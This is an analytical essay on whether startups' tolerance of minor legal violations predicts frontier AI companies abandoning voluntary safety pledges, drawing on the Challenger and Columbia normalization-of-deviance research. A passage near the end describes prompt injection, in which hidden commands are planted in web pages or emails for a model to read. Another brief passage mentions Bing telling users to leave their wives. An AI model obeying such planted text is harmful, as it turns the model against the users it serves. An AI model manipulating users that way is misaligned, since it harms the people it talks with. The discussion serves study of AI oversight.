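# Rule-bending in high-stakes startups and whether it predicts abandoned safety pledges

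## What counts as rule-bending, and what counts as abandoning a safety pledge?

Rule-bending means knowingly breaking, evading or stretching a law, permit condition or procedure when the people involved see the breach as minor and useful. A company might start building before a permit arrives, or skip an internal sign-off to make a launch date. Some technology companies tolerate such breaches because they want to move fast. Several companies that build the most capable AI models have made public safety pledges that no law required, and some have since weakened or worked around them. One hypothesis is that companies that tolerate small legal and procedural violations are more likely to abandon voluntary safety pledges later.

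If rule-bending does predict abandoned safety pledges, the prediction is useful mainly because it can be made early. Permits, fines and lawsuits leave dated public records from a company's first years, while a promise to stop work on a dangerous model leaves almost none until a model is dangerous and stopping is expensive. Before then, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company means its promise, but governments still have to decide how far to rely on it.

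The hypothesis that laxity in small things predicts laxity in large ones doesn't follow from Aristotle's similar claim about honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a man who is truthful where nothing is at stake "will still more be truthful where something ...". A company's leaders could be careless about building permits because they think permits are silly, and still be strict about dangerous models. Aristotle was also describing one man's character, while in a large company the people who file permits may never meet the people who test models.

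### Rule-bending and its neighbours

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates errors from violations by intention. An error is a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, or a bad judgement that the person believed to be right. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. HSE says violations are rarely malicious and usually come from people trying to get the job done despite bad equipment or an unworkable rule.

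HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note from the oil and gas industry, divides the subject into finer categories. One is breaking a rule for the real or assumed benefit of the employer, which is the closest match to the rule-bending that founders defend. Another covers jobs that nobody could finish while following the rules strictly. HPOG also counts misunderstanding a rule as non-compliance, but a company that misreads a form and then corrects it has made an honest error rather than bent a rule.

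Ignorance isn't always an excuse, though. In *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019), the corporate law scholar Elizabeth Pollman argues from directors' duties that directors should be held accountable when they are wilfully ignorant or know that their compliance efforts fall short. By that reasoning, a company whose managers deliberately avoid asking whether they need a permit is bending the rule.

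Openly challenging a law is different from bending it. *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2018) covers conduct ranging from nineteenth-century brewers defying prohibition to technology companies refusing government orders for assistance to protect their users' privacy. Pollman suggests asking whether a company acted openly or in secret, and whether it was seeking a change in the law or reacting to enforcement. A company that refuses an order, announces the refusal and goes to court is challenging the law and leaving the decision to a judge, while a rule-bending company benefits before any such decision. Pollman's example of the electric-scooter companies that angered city officials is harder to classify because they operated openly. If a city's existing rules already forbade the scooters, the companies were bending those rules in public.

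The definition excludes serious fraud because its purpose is to deceive someone in a way that does them real harm, and nobody involved could honestly call it minor. Including fraud would also make the hypothesis trivial, since few people would be surprised that a company which forged its test results had also dropped a pledge. The word "minor" is awkward because the company judges what counts as minor. Managers may see a missing air permit as a paperwork problem even if their neighbors see it as pollution.

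American corporate law disapproves of all knowing violations, large or small. Pollman argues that it restrains them poorly in practice, because shareholders hold the right to enforce the duty of lawful conduct, and they may be badly placed to monitor the company and have an interest in its profits. Restraint therefore depends a good deal on the company's leaders and on how fast regulators react.

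### What a safety pledge contains

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, which is the company's own rules for testing its models and responding when one becomes dangerous.

Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by the AI evaluation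 organisation METR, lists these parts along with conditions for halting deployment and development.

Those halting conditions amount to a pause commitment, or a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, commits signatories "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The signatories agreed to take outside advice on where to set those thresholds. But each company still writes its own framework and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, so a pause commitment can fail without anyone visibly breaking it.

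### Breach, evasion and rewriting

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. It can abandon that promise in any of these ways:

- Breach: it releases an untested model while the promise still stands.
- Evasion: it calls the new model an "update" and argues that the promise covers only new models.
- Rewriting: it changes the promise to "test where practicable", and then releases the model.

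Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts recent cases in much the same way, into ignoring, evading and changing the rules. Gallagher draws on a tracker run by the Midas Project, a campaign group, so the verdicts on particular companies come from a critic. Evasion is the hardest to establish, because some wording is ambiguous and, as Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle the dispute before a model ships. Changing the rules counts as abandonment only when the new version requires less, which can be hard to judge if a company drops one test and adds another.

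Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes two accounts of why breaking a promise is wrong. One is that it violates the rules of a valuable social practice, and the other is that it directly wrongs the person whose expectations are disappointed. If expectations are what matter, an announced revision is much better than a hidden breach, even though the safeguard disappears either way. When the company announces the change, people who relied on the pledge can object, pass a law or take their business elsewhere. After a hidden breach, they go on relying on a protection that no longer exists, and the company has misled them as well as letting them down.

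A company that openly rewrites its own pledge doesn't cancel the obligation, however, because it is releasing itself. Roth notes in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that the person who received a promise is in a special position to release the person who made it.

The Seoul text complicates this because it allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, and this provision covers the paragraph containing the pause commitment. A signatory could argue that it promised to pause only until it published a reason not to. That reading makes the promise nearly worthless, and the governments involved are unlikely to have understood it that way. The UK government told the public that the companies had "committed to" holding back in extreme cases.

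Rewriting a pledge also fits the hypothesis less well than breaching it does. Someone who bends a rule leaves it in place but ignores it. A company with scrupulous lawyers might never do that, and so might rewrite an inconvenient pledge before violating it. Grouping the three forms together could therefore hide a real connection between rule-bending and breach, or make a weak one look general.

### What stands behind a pledge

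On the usual view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, anyone who chooses to make a promise is morally obliged to keep it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for non-compliance and are often not monitored, so a company can sign up, get credit for it and change nothing.

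A legislature can add a penalty afterwards, as California did in September 2025 with SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text). The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

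The law treats the three forms of abandonment differently. Breaching a published framework is a violation. Evasion may also be a violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, though it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Rewriting the framework is lawful if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for non-compliance applies only to the framework that the law requires, so a company can put stricter promises in a separate document that the penalty doesn't cover. Gallagher reports that Anthropic split its commitments in this way.

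New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois went further by requiring large AI companies to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that outside audits remain optional in California and New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from another think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Both can be right, because the state laws give a company a reason to follow its written commitments but much less reason to make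 them demanding.

A pledge made before such a law still counts as voluntary, because nothing compelled the company to make it. But once fines are possible, the company may keep the pledge only to avoid them, so keeping it is weaker evidence of how the company treats a promise that no law enforces.

### Correlation, prediction and cause

The weakest version of the hypothesis is that companies with more recorded rule-bending also have more abandoned safety pledges. Testing it requires both records for a whole group of companies, including those with no permit violations and no abandoned pledges. A collection of scandals isn't enough, because it includes only companies that misbehaved. Uneven scrutiny could also produce a correlation by itself, because compliance records contain only detected violations, and famous companies attract more inspectors, journalists and people checking their pledges.

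For rule-bending to predict an abandoned safety pledge, the violations must come first, and they must improve forecasts made using only what was known at the time. It is easy to bias this test unintentionally, because an old permit dispute starts to look like a warning once a company has dropped a pledge.

The causal claim is that tolerating small violations itself makes a company readier to drop its safety pledges, perhaps because its staff stop noticing breaches. If so, a company that started following permit rules would keep more of its pledges. The obvious alternative explanation is competition. A company under competitive pressure may switch on a data centre before the permit arrives and release a model before the tests are finished. In that case, following permit rules would not make it keep more of its pledges. To test which explanation is right, a researcher would want to compare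 similar companies where an outside event, such as the arrival of a strict new inspector in one state, forced only some of them to follow the rules more strictly. There are so few frontier AI companies that such a comparison will be very hard to find.

The missing causal evidence matters less to a government deciding whether to trust a pledge than to a board that wants its company to keep its promises. The government can use any reliable warning sign, even one that merely accompanies competitive pressure, but the board needs to know what causes companies to break their promises.

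A forecast also has to beat the base rate, which is how common abandonment is in the whole group. Suppose eight of ten companies abandon a pledge. Someone who predicts abandonment for all ten is right eight times. If five of the ten are rule-benders and four of those five abandon, the compliance record doesn't improve the forecast, because the rule-benders' rate is the same 80 percent as the whole group's. Now suppose all five rule-benders abandon, compared with three of the five others, so the rates are 100 percent and 60 percent. Even if rule-bending were unrelated to abandonment, both companies that kept their pledges would be among the five others 22 percent of the time (5/10 × 4/9). Ten companies are therefore too few to establish whether rule-bending predicts abandonment, and the frontier AI industry is not much larger than that.

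It is hard to establish how often companies abandon safety pledges. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the White House, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Guessing zero on that measure for every company would have been right 69 percent of the time, without any knowledge of their permit records. But a zero means only that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without disclosing it.

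The base rate also depends on how abandonment is defined. According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found a way around them within the past two years. If the definition covers all three, a compliance record cannot help predict which of them abandoned a pledge, because all of them did. It could still help predict how soon they did so, how much they gave up, and whether they told anyone.

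## How does breaking a rule come to seem normal inside an organization?

The best-known answer comes from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) reviews the sociologist Diane Vaughan's ten years of research into why NASA launched it. She found that an organization can gradually come to accept as normal what its earlier standards would have called unsafe or wrong, a process she called the normalization of deviance. People now use the phrase for almost any habit of cutting corners, but Vaughan concluded that NASA's staff had largely followed their rules, so her theory doesn't fit startups that break rules on purpose very well.

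### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint so that burning gas could not escape through the side. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. By that standard, any burn on a ring meant that the joint wasn't working as designed.

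The first warning came in 1977, before the shuttle had flown, when engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the pressure to close the joint, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches and squeezed the rings less tightly. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. NASA settled on larger rings and thicker shims (thin spacers that tighten the joint), and in 1980 it declared the safety margin adequate.

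Once flights began, Vaughan found, decisions about the rings went through the same five steps again and again:

1. Signal of danger: engineers inspect the recovered boosters and find damage that the design should have prevented.
2. Official acknowledgement: the group responsible for the boosters treats the damage as a possible threat to the next flight.
3. Review: engineers look for a cause, perhaps make a small repair, and estimate how much damage the joint could survive.
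4. Official acceptance: the group concludes in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Launch: the shuttle comes home, and everyone involved has one more reason to trust the judgement.

The next time engineers found damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original standard, under which hot gas should never reach the rings.

The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, left a burn 0.053 inches deep in a primary O-ring. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty that shielded the rings and began testing new ways to apply it, and the flights continued. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, treats this first acceptance as the critical one. A NASA manager told her "You can't go back" after accepting the first anomaly, and compared it to losing your virginity.

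In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", its label for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Yet for the next three years, engineers contradicted that classification by accepting burns on the grounds that the backup ring would hold if the primary one failed.

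In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three nights of freezing weather in Florida, and its O-rings came back in the worst condition so far, according to Vaughan. Engineers suspected the cold, but they also suspected other causes and thought such weather was unlikely to return. Nobody hurried to collect temperature data. Later that year, a different joint came back with burns on its backup O-ring, which meant the primary ring had failed. NASA responded with a "launch constraint", and the Presidential Commission found that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, regularly waived it.

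By mid-1985 burns were appearing on every flight. This reassured the engineers, because they expected their new way of seating the rings to cause more burns. The 1981 burn was still the deepest ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. So the damage worsened mostly in how often it occurred and which rings it reached, which made the change easier to miss than a steadily deepening burn would have been.

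The record of safe flights was also much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth. Even if every launch had carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would have been a 29 percent chance that the first 24 all succeeded (0.95 to the power of 24).

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F. Engineers had never opposed a launch so late. NASA's managers challenged the analysis, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The engineers had too little data on cold joints to prove that the cold was dangerous, partly because everyone had agreed a year earlier that the cold-weather damage was a fluke.

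### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan explains this history with three elements. In the first, which she calls the production of culture, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to share a belief that the joint was safe. When damage on one flight was followed by a repair and several clean flights, the problem looked solved. The two groups made these judgments together, though Vaughan had expected to find managers overriding worried engineers throughout. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves accepted the damage in assessments they wrote earlier.

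The culture of production refers to the outside pressures that made this belief convenient. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a space bus that would largely pay for itself, so its funding depended on frequent launches. After the fourth flight NASA declared the shuttle "operational", and after that engineers found it hard to justify stopping for tests. Money also shaped what people worried about. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent much more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster without a parachute sank and was expensive to replace, while burned O-rings cost little.

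Her third element, structural secrecy, explains why senior officials and safety staff didn't step in. Each launch went through a four-level review that began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. By the top level, the review was down to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had dropped out without anyone having to hide them. NASA's safety staff relied on the booster engineers to tell them which problems were serious, and the engineers had already decided that this problem wasn't.

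Of the three, the culture of production probably applies best to startups, where investors and competitors can create the kind of pressure that Congress put on NASA. Structural secrecy requires layers of management. The founders of a twenty-person company usually know which permits are missing, but the board of a large AI company may see only a short summary of months of model testing.

### NASA mostly followed its rules

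Vaughan chose the Challenger case because she was looking for misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She checked the three most controversial rule violations in the report against NASA's written procedures and found that the actions complied in all three cases.

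When members of the commission heard that Mulloy had "waived" the launch constraint, they mistakenly thought he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review, and the constraint existed to trigger that review. The phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts also alarmed the commission. Vaughan found it on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because NASA's procedures required engineers to judge whatever risk remained after they had done all they could.

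In her 1997 article, Vaughan goes further and says that managers obeyed every launch rule. That is hard to reconcile with some of the commission's evidence. The burn from November 1981 never appeared in the top-level review for the next flight, and Marshall left it out of the system it used to track other anomalies. Vaughan also argues that managers who thought the launch unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when temperatures were forecast to reach 40 to 50°F. But that was still below the engineers' limit of 53°F, so the decision not to wait shows at most that the managers weren't very worried about the cold.

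She may also understate the early dissent. She says the Presidential Commission misread a 1977 memo in which the NASA engineer Leon Ray called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint unchanged and listed ways to fix it. But the commission also found a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray and signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

These doubts don't undermine her main finding that a safety standard can collapse through authorised steps, without anyone cheating. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, disliked that conclusion and told her that she made the people involved "sound like puppets".

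When a startup begins building before its permit arrives, its managers know that they are breaking a rule, so Vaughan's theory can't explain that first decision. Engineers wrongly concluded that the joint was safe when the shuttle returned, whereas startup managers who aren't fined conclude that enforcement is weak, and they may well be right.

Vaughan's theory is more useful for explaining what happens after the first breach. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, she allows that people may see the first act as deviant but stop seeing it that way when nothing bad follows. Newcomers who object are told that this is how things work here, and they go along with it. She suggests that something similar happened at Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Startup founders might knowingly skip a permit that their tenth site manager later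 skips without thinking about it.

If breaches become normal in this way, they may not predict much about other kinds of conduct. NASA tolerated burned O-rings but grounded the shuttle to repair other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. It also postponed Challenger's last flight three times. Its tolerance was specific to the O-rings and had grown as shuttles kept returning safely despite the damage.

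Vaughan's finding also suggests how an AI company that carefully obeys the law could weaken a safety pledge in small steps. It could test a model, find it slightly over a danger threshold, review the result, and raise the threshold through its proper procedure. It could then do the same with the next model.

### When people know they are breaking the rule

In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand start from deliberate wrongdoing. They define corruption broadly, as the misuse of authority for personal gain or for the benefit of a department or a whole organization. That includes plenty of conduct more serious than operating without a permit, but rule-bending startups raise the same question the two scholars ask, which is how a group of otherwise decent people can do wrong every day without feeling bad about it.

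"The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations" describes three processes that reinforce one another. One of them, institutionalization, begins when someone, often a leader, breaks a rule and it pays off. People remember that it worked and build it into the organization's routines. Eventually each employee handles only a small piece of it, and nobody has to decide to break the rule any more. For example, a company that once opened a site before an inspection might later use a standard project plan that puts the opening date before the inspection date.

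Employees may rationalize breaking a rule by saying that the law is vague, that nobody got hurt, that competitors do worse, or that the rule stands in the way of something more important. Startup founders often use the last excuse. Such excuses let people break a rule and still think of themselves as honest.

Newcomers learn the practice through socialization, as part of the job, so it can outlast everyone who started it. Ashforth and Anand describe some people who are drawn in by rewards, others who start with a trivial breach and move on to larger ones, and others who slide into wrongdoing while looking for a reasonable compromise. Psychologists have also tested whether breaches grow step by step in laboratory experiments on dishonesty.

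| | Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Normalization of corruption (Ashforth and Anand) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | People mean to follow the rules and do the job safely | Someone deliberately breaks a rule for gain |
| Awareness | Low, since each step looks correct at the time | High at first, then dulled by excuses and routine |
| Trigger | An unexpected fault that causes no harm | A breach that pays off and that leaders tolerate |
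| What stops it | Clearer warnings, independent reviewers, less pressure to produce | Early punishment by leaders, or exposure from outside |

The second account fits most startup rule-bending better. It also gives the hypothesis about safety pledges a more believable mechanism, because an excuse for breaking one rule can be reused for another. The complaint that "the county permit office is too slow" applies only to that office, but the argument that "rules written by people who don't understand the technology don't bind us" works equally well against a safety framework, at least once the people who wrote the framework have left. The reasons a company gives for its breaches may therefore be more informative than the number of breaches.

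Ashforth and Anand built this theory from published cases of wrongdoing. They did not follow a sample of companies to see how often small breaches spread.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and punctured the left wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that shedding foam violated the shuttle's design requirements, but NASA's managers had come to treat it as a maintenance job between flights.

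The foam's history was much like the O-rings'. Early flights came back with damaged heat-shield tiles, engineers repaired them, and the damage became routine. After a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers logged the event in a lower category than earlier ones. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain any. Unlike the O-ring problem, the foam problem didn't lead to a series of worried memos, perhaps because NASA had budgeted for tile damage from the beginning.

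After Challenger, NASA replaced or transferred the managers involved, revised its launch reviews, brought astronauts into management and set up a headquarters safety office. Vaughan argues that these reforms dealt mainly with individuals and procedures and left the causes in place. The safety office lacked direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, whose funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check. Budget cuts then shrank the safety workforce again, and NASA had a new schedule to meet for the space station. Many people at NASA believed that the agency had changed so much that they had nothing to learn from the old accident.

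The habits also persisted after the second accident. The board told NASA to change its culture. NASA gave contractors about three weeks over Christmas to bid for the work, and later added ten days. The winning firm surveyed the staff, and 40 percent replied.

Vaughan had predicted another accident in her 1996 book, and Columbia made her theory famous inside NASA. But Columbia is a less independent case than it looks, because Vaughan helped investigators look for the pattern they found. She explains in *NASA Revisited* that she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The accident itself doesn't prove much either, because a loss was likely even without any drift in standards. Columbia was lost on the 88th flight after Challenger, and if each of those flights had carried a steady 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one loss would have been 59 percent. The paperwork is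 stronger evidence, since it shows NASA downgrading a known fault while it continued.

### Hindsight and thin evidence

Critics can object that people recognise normalization of deviance only after something has gone wrong. Every organization that runs complicated machinery accepts some faults. NASA put more than 700 shuttle parts in the same failure category as the boosters, and it described risks as acceptable throughout the vehicle. Two of those accepted risks each destroyed a shuttle. A researcher who starts from an accident will find earlier decisions that look like a gradual lowering of standards, and will miss the hundreds of similar decisions that turned out fine.

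Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, the Presidential Commission called only the seven who had opposed it, and Vaughan criticizes the commission for this. She instead reconstructed the decisions in the order they happened, using documents people wrote before they knew the outcome.

That method answers part of the objection. Someone reading NASA's files in 1984 could have seen that the rings were burning, that the design allowed for no burning, and that NASA kept flying. That reader couldn't have known that accepting the burns was a mistake. Engineers should revise a standard that proves too strict, and to an outsider this looks the same as drift. It helps to ask whether anyone can explain the fault and whether reviewers still compare it with the original standard. NASA did poorly on both counts, since its engineers could describe the burns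 but didn't understand why they kept happening. But nobody has shown that asking these questions would identify the dangerous cases without also flagging many harmless ones.

Safety pledges are easier to study in this respect because outsiders can compare successive versions of a published safety framework and see whether the company has weakened a requirement, without waiting for an accident. They still have to judge whether the company had a good reason.

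The wider research doesn't settle how common the process is. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and found 147 papers, of which 33 met their criteria. The papers covered hospitals, oil and gas, railways, aviation and several other industries. From them the reviewers drew seven recurring factors:

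- growing used to risk
- pressure to produce
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- the absence of bad consequences
- how an organization responds to early warnings

They arranged these in a loop, in which a shortcut that does no harm makes the next one more likely.

Some examples are closer to deliberate rule-bending than Challenger was. Train drivers under pressure to be punctual reinterpreted signals so they could go faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. Experienced pilots got used to bad weather and took more risks in it than novices did. New safety equipment could also backfire, because workers treated it as a solution and felt free to skip older precautions.

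This evidence is thin. The reviewers classify 13 of the 33 papers as conceptual articles, and most of the others start from accidents, failures or malpractice claims. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies because, they said, the usual tools don't suit conceptual papers and case studies. A collection like this can show that investigators in many industries recognise the pattern, but not how often tolerated shortcuts lead to disaster, because it contains few organizations that tolerated shortcuts and had no accident.

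The closest thing to a measurement in the review by Sedlar and colleagues is a study of NASA by Dillon, Rogers and others, which found that reports of shuttle anomalies declined in the years before each accident. Dillon and colleagues think staff had stopped reporting familiar faults, but successful repairs would also reduce the number of reports.

The review leaves out finance, retail and other fields without obvious physical danger, because people there probably break rules for different reasons and with different consequences. Much of what startups get wrong, such as licences, filings and permits, also involves no obvious physical danger, so applying the concept to these lapses means extrapolating from places like operating theatres and refineries.

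### AI products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in 2025. He worries that companies let language models take consequential actions even though the models don't reliably follow instructions. The risk is greatest when an attacker can plant text for the model to read, such as a hidden command in a web page or an email, a technique known as prompt injection. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Rehberger's argument that because most uses go well, companies gradually drop human oversight and mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for security. Willison had been wondering whether anyone would take the problem seriously before it caused a public disaster.

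The comparison with NASA works well in one way, because the companies may break no law or rule of their own and may sincerely believe that their products are safe enough. Rehberger describes a drift away from sound security practice, so his case is closer to that of Vaughan's engineers than to that of a founder who ignores a permit. He gives an argument and examples but does not measure how far companies have relaxed their checks.

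A record without incidents is also even weaker evidence of safety for AI products than it was for the shuttle, because attackers, unlike cold weather, wait for a valuable target. A company can learn a good deal from millions of harmless sessions about how often its product fails by accident, but very little about what will happen when a competent attacker targets it.

The same caution applies to the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. Each safe flight gave NASA at least some evidence about the next one, because it kept flying the same basic joint. But AI companies keep releasing more capable models, which may be able to do dangerous things that earlier ones could not, so a run of harmless releases is a poor reason to skip the tests on the next model.

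## Why do startups bend rules on purpose?

Startups bend rules on purpose mainly because it pays. A startup has limited cash and competitors close behind it, and the fine for skipping a permit is often much smaller than the value of a few months' head start. Many founders also think the rules they break are bad and that breaking them is the fastest way to change them. Some of them are right, so a company's violations alone don't show whether its leaders are careless about danger or only impatient with a pointless rule.

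### "Move fast and break things"

Facebook's early motto is the best-known statement of this attitude, although the company used it mainly as advice about software. In *Facebook IPO*, a letter to investors before the company first sold shares to the public, founder Mark Zuckerberg (2012) explained that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Facebook's engineers released small changes, watched how people used them and fixed what went wrong. They could test thousands of versions of the site at once, so a bad change might annoy some users for a few hours before an engineer removed it.

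Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, 'Move Fast And Break Things'?* quotes a lecture-hall clip in which a younger Zuckerberg put the idea more broadly than the letter, which doesn't recommend breaking laws. He said that people were often too careful, and that it was more useful to make things happen and "apologize later". That advice can apply to permits as well as web pages.

In 2014 Zuckerberg changed Facebook's motto from "Move fast and break things" to "Move fast with stable infra[structure]". *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* (Hoffmann, 2014) quotes him as saying that breaking things "wasn't helping us to move faster" because engineers had to stop and fix the bugs. That reason concerns harm to Facebook, and a company that considers only harm to itself has no reason to slow down when the damage falls on others.

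The new wording never became popular outside the company, as Zuckerberg admitted in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Facebook Doesn't 'Move Fast And Break Things' Anymore*. The old one had become shorthand for how technology companies behave. Meyer (2023) recalls in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things* that a venture capitalist declared the era over in 2019, and that Zuckerberg brought back "move fast" about three years later. Meyer saw the same haste in the race to release chatbots, when Microsoft's Bing told users to leave their wives and Google's Bard made factual errors in a public demonstration. Those failures were embarrassing but not illegal. Many companies ship buggy software and still file their permits on time, so the motto alone is weak evidence of how a company treats the law.

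### Building a business on a change in the law

For some companies, breaking or stretching the law is part of the business plan. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title phrase for starting a business whose success depends heavily on getting the law changed. Ordinary corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal, but a regulatory entrepreneur needs the law to change before the business is secure, and may start operating in the meantime.

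Barry and Pollman describe a common sequence. The company enters the market under a generous reading of the law, perhaps arguing that legislators couldn't have meant to ban a service that didn't yet exist. It then grows quickly, often at a loss, until it is "too big to ban". If officials act against it, the company asks its customers to flood them with emails and petitions. A regulator's credible promise not to enforce the existing law is as good for the company commercially as a new statute.

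Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, predicted that the home-rental company Airbnb would become a viable global business before officials could finish debating, passing and enforcing new rules. He thought public opinion would be on its side by then.

Whether the strategy works depends on the product, the law and the people who enforce it:

| | Helps the company | Hurts the company |
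|---|---|---|
| Product | Software that can take on new users almost free | A service that needs custom work for each client |
| Customers | Numerous, easy to contact and fond of the product, with some who are wealthy and some whose stories win sympathy | Few, or unwilling to act |
| Penalty | A fine on the company | Prison for its executives |
| Level of law | City or state | National |
| Who decides | Elected officials | Judges appointed for life |

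Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both had eager users, but they were fighting national copyright law in federal courts, where petitions have little influence. Both went bankrupt. The threat of prison also deters companies. Barry and Pollman say mobile-payment companies have become more cautious about licensing rules because running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some states.

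Startups are better placed to take these risks than established companies, which have profitable businesses to lose. Startup investors also expect many failures and can lose only what they put in. But Barry and Pollman based this account on prominent companies, and a startup that broke a rule, paid a fine and quietly closed would be much harder to find. Their cases are therefore better evidence of how the strategy works than of how often it succeeds.

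Corporate law does little to stop this approach. Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but Pollman notes in *Corporate Disobedience* that directors lose this protection when they knowingly break the law. However, shareholders are poorly placed to enforce that rule, so a violation usually costs the company only the regulator's fine.

### Why small fines don't deter a growing company

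Consider an invented company that needs a city permit to open, and suppose the permit takes six months. Opening immediately would earn it $400,000 a month, or $2.4 million before the permit arrives. There is a 50 percent chance that the city will penalize it, and the fine is $300,000. The expected fine is the probability of a penalty times its size:

0.5 × $300,000 = $150,000

On average, the company gains $2.25 million by opening without the permit. Even if the city were certain to catch it, it would still gain $2.1 million. At the original rate of detection, the city would have to raise the fine above $4.8 million, sixteen times its current level, to make the violation unprofitable.

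Suppose the company grows tenfold and does the same thing in a similar city. Six months are now worth $24 million, but the expected fine is still $150,000. The fine has dropped from about 6 percent of the gain to about 0.6 percent, although neither city has become more lenient.

If the first city could shut the company for a year instead of fining it, a 50 percent chance of closure would cost the company $2.4 million on average and cancel the whole gain. That cost would rise as the company grew, because a larger business loses more by closing. Becoming too big to ban is therefore very valuable. A company with half a million loyal customers can easily pay a fixed fine, and its customers' protests make closure less likely.

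The calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to the company's reputation, and any harm the permit was meant to prevent. The company has little financial reason to consider that harm if it falls on other people. A startup with four months of cash left may ignore even a very large fine, since waiting for the permit would bankrupt it anyway.

California's penalty for breaking a published AI safety framework has the same weakness. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. Most safety pledges carry no fine.

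This suggests that a company that skips permits whenever the fine is small may also break its pledges when doing so costs little, even if its staff have not grown used to danger. For example, it might keep a pledge while breaking it would drive away large customers, and drop it once those customers would stay. If so, the size of the penalties a company has been willing to risk would predict abandoned pledges better than the number of rules it has broken.

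### Do rule-breakers become founders?

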